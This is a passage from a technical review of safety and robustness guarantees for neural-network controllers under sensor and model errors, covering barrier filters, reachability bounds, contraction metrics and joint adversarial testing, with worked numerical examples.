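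But the estimator also depends on the sensors. If two position readings one second apart can each be wrong by 25 cm, the average speed calculated from them can be wrong by 0.5 m/s. According to the 2025 paper by Nanayakkara and colleagues, most modifications for other kinds of uncertainty assume that the true state is available.

Few barrier methods cover both state-estimate and model errors in general. Besides their own method, Lindemann and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Garg and Panagou, which handles estimation errors together with disturbances added to the dynamics.

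| Method | Estimation error | Error in the dynamics | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Stays in the safe set if a safe command always exists |
| Garg and Panagou | Yes | Added disturbances | Safety and reaching a goal in a fixed time |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Only errors that act like a wrong command | Stays in the original or an inflated set |
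| Van Wijk and colleagues | Yes | No | Stays safe, with limited commands |
| Rober and colleagues, worst-case filter | Yes | No | Stays safe while the second check succeeds |
| Rober and colleagues, learned filter | Yes | No | None |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Stays in a smaller set, with unlimited commands |

### Training under both errors with limited commands

*Robustness-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning under Uncertainties in Dynamics Modeling and State Estimates* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both errors during training, whereas a filter corrects a policy afterward. The method assumes a limit on each error and uses ReLU networks to describe the dynamics and the uncertainties.

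This choice makes an exact search for the worst case possible. For a fixed set of ReLUs that output 0, the network is a linear function, and the worst point of a linear function over a region with flat sides is easy to find. A solver can find the worst state itself, whereas boxes or linear bounds only limit how bad it could be. Exact searches in general can take a long time, however, because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such sets.

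Pan and colleagues use the search to find the states that most violate their robustness conditions, and prioritize these states in training. They also derive a necessary condition for the training problem to have a solution, which relates the uncertainties to control saturation, the point at which a motor reaches its maximum output. This condition lets them check in advance the region from which the controller can bring the system to its target. It also gives the largest uncertainties worth training against, and training at that level makes the controller as robust as possible.

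The cart on the ridge has a limit of this kind. Suppose its motor can add at most 0.8 m/s in either direction. With a perfect sensor, the controller can hold the cart against a push of up to 0.6 m/s if the cart starts within 20 cm of the crest. With no push, it can hold the cart near the crest despite a position error of up to 25 cm.

With both errors, no controller can keep the cart safe. The sensor can place the cart at the crest whenever the cart is within 25 cm of the crest, so the controller issues the same commands whether the push is to the left or to the right. Those commands cannot cancel both pushes, so in at least one case the cart gets 25 cm away. At that distance, the slide and the push together reach 0.85 m/s, which is more than the motor can oppose. In general, the motor must be able to provide at least e + w. Changing α cannot help because it does not make the motor stronger.

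Pan and colleagues tested their method in simulation, including on a quadrotor following a three-dimensional path. As with CAROL, any guarantee for a real system depends on correct error limits.

### Safety without a return

Barrier guarantees ensure that a system stays in a safe set, but most don't cover how well it performs there. As with reachable sets, adding up the lowest reward in the set at each step gives a lower bound on the return. For the loading robot this bound is 0, because a robot that never moves stays safe but earns no reward.

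A filter also changes the policy's behaviour, so a return certificate for the unfiltered policy no longer applies. The filter can raise or lower the return. Suppose again that the loading robot earns a reward of 10 if it ends the episode on the platform and within 0.5 m of the edge, and that its camera error is at most 20 cm and its grip is between 1 and 1.5.

| Length of episode | Worst-case return without the filter | Worst-case return with the filter |
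|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 0 | 10 |

After two seconds, the unfiltered robot is between 7 and 49 cm from the edge, so it always earns the reward. The filtered robot can still be 56 cm away if the camera's distance reading is too low and the grip is good. By three seconds, the unfiltered robot may have driven off the platform, while the filtered one is safe and at most 48 cm from the edge.

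## Why do joint guarantees become loose?

A joint certificate can be low because the joint worst case really is bad, as it was for the vehicle beside the ditch, where the calculation was exact. It can also be low because the method lost information and allowed for behaviour that cannot occur.

A failed reach-avoid check is ambiguous in the same way. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 proof that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Some looseness is therefore unavoidable, but much of it has causes that appear even in a system with one variable.

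### A system with a known worst case

Let x be a system's deviation from its target, and suppose that

x′ = x + u + w and u = −0.5(x + ν),

where x′ is the next deviation, u the command, ν the sensor error and w a disturbance. Both errors can be up to 0.1 in either direction. Substituting the command into the dynamics gives x′ = 0.5x − 0.5ν + w. If the deviation is at most e now, it is at most 0.5e + 0.15 at the next step. Starting from 0, it approaches 0.3 and never exceeds it.

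A method that bounds the controller and the dynamics separately first bounds the command by 0.5(e + 0.1) in either direction. It then combines every such command with every possible state, so its bound on the next deviation is 1.5e + 0.15. After ten steps, this bound is 17.

Now let the coefficient on x in the dynamics vary between 0.9 and 1.1. At 1.1, the controller removes less of each deviation, so the exact bound on the next deviation becomes 0.6e + 0.15, and the limit rises to 0.375. The table gives calculations for this invented system, starting from 0.

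| Allowed errors | True limit on the deviation | Separate bound after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient only | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor only | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| Disturbance only | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Sensor and disturbance | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| All three | 0.375 | 27.2 |

The rise from 0.3 to 0.375 is a real effect of the uncertain coefficient. The coefficient's uncertainty has no effect on a system at its target, but it weakens the feedback that damps the other two errors. Any amount above 0.375 in the last row is looseness.

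The effect on a return certificate is just as large. If the reward at each of ten steps is 1 − |x|, the true worst-case return is 7.6 with a known coefficient and 7.2 with an uncertain one, but the separate method certifies only −21 and −33, respectively.

### Lost correlation between state and action

As with the loading robot, the separate method ignores how the command depends on the state. With a coefficient a on the state and a feedback gain k, the true deviation is multiplied by |a − k| at each step, while the separate bound is multiplied by |a| + |k|. A controller that reduces the true deviation can therefore have a looser certificate. For example, raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the true limit on the deviation from 0.3 to 0.21 but raises the separate bound after ten steps from 17 to 129.

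*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) says that this approach "essentially treats neural networks controllers as adversaries". *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) and *POLAR-Express* (2023) also say that such methods give coarse results because they lose the links between the controller and the system.

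The same loss can happen inside a single formula, because interval methods treat a variable that appears twice as two independent variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which a stability proof needs an expression to be at most 0. The standard form of the expression has a computed range of −5.75 to 1.5, so the proof fails. An algebraically equal form gives a range of −5 to 0, and the proof succeeds.

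Linear bounds on the network, such as those from CROWN, keep most of the correlation, but the gap between the network and the line acts like an extra disturbance. In the example, a constant gap of 0.05 would raise the limit from 0.3 to 0.4. But the gap usually widens as the range of inputs grows. If it were 0.6 times the current deviation, the bound would be multiplied by 1.1 at every step and again grow without limit. This may partly explain CAROL's short horizons.

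### Boxes around rotated sets

Some looseness remains even when one calculation covers both the controller and the dynamics. Suppose a system with two variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step and multiplies it by 0.8. If the calculation encloses the possible states in an upright square, the rotated square fits only inside a new upright square with sides √2 times as long. The computed square therefore grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 at every step, although the true set shrinks.

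After ten steps, a square that began with a half-width of 1 has an actual half-width of 0.11, but the method computes 3.4. Noise makes this worse, because the method also wraps each step's new errors in boxes and enlarges those boxes at every later step.

This is the wrapping effect. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for how interval errors compound around a control loop. Shapes that can turn with the set avoid much of the effect but take more computation. In this example a circle would be enough, since rotating a circle does not change it.

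### Combinations that cannot occur

A certificate can also be exact for its stated set of errors but too low for the real system, because the set includes combinations of errors that never happen. One common case is when the analysis lets an unknown constant change at every step.

This makes no difference in the one-variable system, where the worst coefficient is 1.1 at every step and the worst sensor error and disturbance always push in the same direction. It does make a difference when the controller overcorrects. With a gain of 1.5 and a coefficient of 1, x′ = −0.5x − 1.5ν + w, so a deviation to one side is followed by a smaller one on the other. If the sensor has a constant offset and the disturbance is a steady wind, each of unknown size up to 0.1, the deviation never exceeds 0.25. If both can reverse at every step, they can reinforce each swing, and the limit rises to 0.5.

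In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) object to most attack models for this reason, because such models let the wind blow hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. They also limit how much an error can change between steps, usually to a fifth of the limit on its size. With that ratio, the deviation in the example again stays within 0.25.

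The two errors may also never peak at the same time. Suppose that |ν| + |w| can never exceed 0.1 in the original system, perhaps because the sensor is least accurate in calm fog and the disturbance is strongest in clear, windy weather. The limit is then 0.2 instead of 0.3. Joint methods that take a separate range for each error cannot represent this constraint.

An oversized uncertainty set can also make the policy itself worse. Schott and colleagues ran a standard robust planning algorithm in a grid world with a rather large set of allowed dynamics, and the resulting policy was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal.

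### Sensor errors converted into disturbances

A sensor error ν changes the command by at most L|ν|, where L is the controller's Lipschitz constant. As in the joint bound for barrier functions, we can therefore treat the error as a disturbance of at most that size in the command.

For the original controller, L is 0.5, and the conversion does not loosen the limit. For a neural network, the available value of L is often an overestimate or comes from a steep region that the system never visits. If the only proven value were 5, the sensor error would count as a disturbance of 0.5, and the limit would be 1.2 instead of 0.3.

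Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the tightest possible interval bound on a function's output is never wider than a Lipschitz bound. It can be much narrower. For inputs between −1 and 1, x² has a Lipschitz constant of 2, which allows its output to vary by 4, but the output varies by only 1.

In principle, conversion need not lose information. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an adversary that corrupts both the observations and the actions of a team of agents. It proves that the team's expected return under this attack equals its expected return in a modified process where only the environment's functions, including its dynamics, have changed. This result keeps the full relation between state, false observation and action, while the Lipschitz shortcut keeps only the size of the error.

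### The cost of splitting

Splitting sets into cells, as in reachability analysis, reduces several of these losses. In the one-variable system, x starts at exactly 0, so there is nothing to split at first, and the method has to split the range again at every step. With m equal cells, each step multiplies the separate bound by 0.5 + 1/m instead of 1.5.

The last two columns of the table show how the same splitting would scale to larger systems. One system has six state variables, and the other has 14 quantities to split: six state variables, six sensor errors and two unknown parameters.

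| Parts per variable | Bound after ten steps | Cells, six variables | Cells, 14 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 4,096 | 270 million |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1 million | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 0.31 | 10¹² | 10²⁸ |

A disturbance that is added to the state doesn't need splitting, because the worst case is at one end of its range and one calculation covers it exactly. Splitting takes the most computation for quantities that pass through the network or multiply the state, such as sensor errors and unknown parameters.

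Harapanahalli and colleagues (2023) derived a formula that shows what splitting can achieve. After time t, the distance between the computed box and the true trajectory is at most

e^(ct) × W + [(e^(ct) − 1)/c] × (ℓ₁N + ℓ₂D).

W measures the initial uncertainty, N the error in the bounds on the network, and D the uncertainty in the disturbance. The constants ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ bound how strongly the command and the disturbance affect the motion, and c is the rate at which the boxes expand. Smaller cells reduce W and N but not D, and they can reduce c because each covers a smaller region.

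Their algorithm therefore splits only where and when a box is growing too fast, and it often reuses earlier bounds on the network, which usually take the most computation. On the double integrator from the earlier table, without noise, it computed a final set with an area of 0.10 in 0.08 seconds. Reducing the area to 0.0075 took 0.83 seconds. The linear program of Everett and colleagues, with 16 equal parts, took 3.1 seconds to reach 0.010.

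### Contraction

An alternative to propagating boxes is to prove that errors shrink over time. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories under the same disturbances approach each other at some minimum rate. If each step multiplies the distance between them by at most ρ < 1 and adds at most δ of new error, the total deviation never exceeds δ/(1 − ρ), however long the episode.

For the one-variable system, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.15, which gives exactly 0.3. With the uncertain coefficient, ρ is 0.6 and the result is exactly 0.375. The rotating system contracts by a factor of 0.8 in ordinary distance, so a circle around the initial square would shrink to a radius of 0.15 after ten steps, close to the true half-width of 0.11.

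Most systems do not contract in ordinary distance, so the proof needs a metric, a measure of distance that can vary from place to place. Recent methods train a neural network to serve as this metric. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports the first formally verified neural metric for a pendulum under neural network control.

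In March 2026, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov trained a controller and a metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Their proof bounds each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix by an interval and requires finding the worst matrix within those intervals. The interval endpoints have more than 10³⁰ combinations, but an older theorem reduces the number to check to 1,024. They also split only two of the ten variables, the roll and pitch angles, which gave 100 cells, whereas splitting all ten into ten parts each would have given ten billion.

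Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The verified region covers positions up to 10 units from the origin along each axis, speeds up to 5 along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. But the proof does not show that the quadrotor stays in this region, and in some simulated flights it left before the controller brought it back.

The model includes neither sensor noise nor disturbances. In principle, contraction also limits their effect, but the limit can be loose. With the paper's settings (a contraction rate of 0.1 and a metric that can scale squared distances by a factor of 1 to 50), a standard calculation gives a bound under which a constant disturbance could shift the state by up to √50/0.1, or about 71, times its size. A sensor error would be multiplied by the controller's sensitivity before this factor applies.

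### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Two policies can behave almost identically and have very different certificates, as *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* shows with a simulated unicycle. The training penalizes the volume of the reachable sets that CROWN computes. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 4 made these sets much smaller but hardly changed the sampled trajectories, so the difference in size came almost entirely from looseness in the computed sets.

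Adding a penalty on changes between successive sets produced a guarantee that was not limited to a fixed number of steps. In one test, the computed set at step 23 lay inside the set at step 22, so the system can never leave the step-22 set once it is inside. The method also worked for a quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps. Only the starting state was uncertain in these tests. Noise at every step would make it harder for one set to fit inside the previous one.

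Kresse and colleagues repair a finished controller instead. Their controllers divide the state space into cells and use one fixed action in each, so the analysis need not approximate a network. When a computed set contains an unsafe state, the method searches for safer actions at that step. If it finds none, it moves back one step at a time, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to brake in time. It changes the actions only in the cells involved and then verifies the controller again.

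This worked for controllers in three tasks, including adaptive cruise control. But a failed repair is still ambiguous, because even an exhaustive search shows only that no repair passes this particular analysis. Sensor noise would also remove part of the method's advantage, since near the border between two cells the controller could take either cell's action.

### Measuring looseness with joint attacks

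The true worst-case return lies between the certificate and the return under any attack, so the certificate can be loose by at most the gap between the two. In the one-variable system with all three errors, an attack that always uses a coefficient of 1.1, a sensor error of −0.1 and a disturbance of 0.1 lowers the return to 7.2. A certificate of 7.2 is therefore exact, while one of −33 could be loose by up to about 40.

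The attack must use every error that the certificate covers. Attacking only the sensor would produce a deviation of at most 0.1, and attacking only the disturbance would produce 0.2, so even an exact limit of 0.375 would look loose. Random testing is weaker still, with a typical deviation of only about 0.07 if both errors vary uniformly within their limits and the coefficient is 1. The search must also cover whole episodes. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that a change to the dynamics at one moment can alter all later states even if the policy does not react immediately.

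Few studies attack both the observations and the dynamics at once. Liang and colleagues trained an adversary that alters the observation and the action at every step, and tested it on five simulated robots. Their training method, which repeatedly trains agents and adversaries against each other, gave higher returns under this attack than the alternatives, by over 20% on the humanoid. Altering actions covers errors that act through the motors, such as a weak actuator, but not every change in the dynamics.

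*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of more than 60 test tasks, lets users disturb the observations and the environment together, but its main experiments report no results for that combination. Schott and colleagues tested only attacks on observations and left attacks on the dynamics for future work. Literature searches found no study that compares a joint certificate with the strongest joint attack on the same policy.

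As with the smoothing certificates, a large gap may only mean that the attack was weak. In Liang and colleagues' tests of observation attacks, relaxing the limit on how fast the errors could change made the trained attack less harmful to one robustly trained policy. The true worst case cannot become less harmful when the adversary has more options, so the search must have missed better attacks in the larger set.

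Looseness can also be checked without an attack, by setting every error to zero, starting the analysis from a small box, and comparing the computed sets with simulated trajectories. In the one-variable system, an initial uncertainty of 0.01 actually shrinks to 0.00001 after ten steps, but the separate method computes 0.58. Because every error is zero, this growth comes from looseness in the analysis, not from the errors.
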